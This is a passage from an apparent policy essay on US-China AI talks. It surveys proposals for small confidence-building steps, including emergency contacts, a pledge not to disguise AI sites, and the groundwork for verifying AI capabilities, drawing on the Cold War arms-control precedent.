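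Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the case more carefully. Xiao writes that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese progress in AI as a strategic threat, imposing sanctions and export controls and reviewing Chinese models. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which leaves the United States to set most of it.

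Xiao proposes starting with matters on which neither country has to reveal much. The governments could name emergency contacts for AI incidents, list kinds of infrastructure that neither should attack with AI, and work together against criminals and terrorists. A technical group could compare methods for testing AI models. Xiao also advises both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The American chip rules of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

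Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests another way to keep the first steps easy. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this restraint sensible, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. The two governments could likewise say that they will not disguise large AI sites, since neither appears to be doing so on a large scale now. Such a statement would demand little of either government, but one that later wanted to hide a site would also lose little by dropping it.

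The Soviet case gives some support to starting small. Moscow accepted inspectors at army exercises fifteen months before it signed the INF Treaty, which let both sides practise inspections. But Gorbachev had already decided to seek much larger agreements, so accepting the inspectors may have been an early sign of his policy rather than a cause of the later agreements. Neither Trump nor Xi has announced a comparable aim for AI.

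Small steps will not lead to verification unless somebody prepares for it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The dialogue could also do part of what the Standing Consultative Commission did, by giving each government a private place to ask, for example, why the other had covered a cooling yard. The commission's members based such questions on a treaty, but American and Chinese officials would first have to agree on rules.
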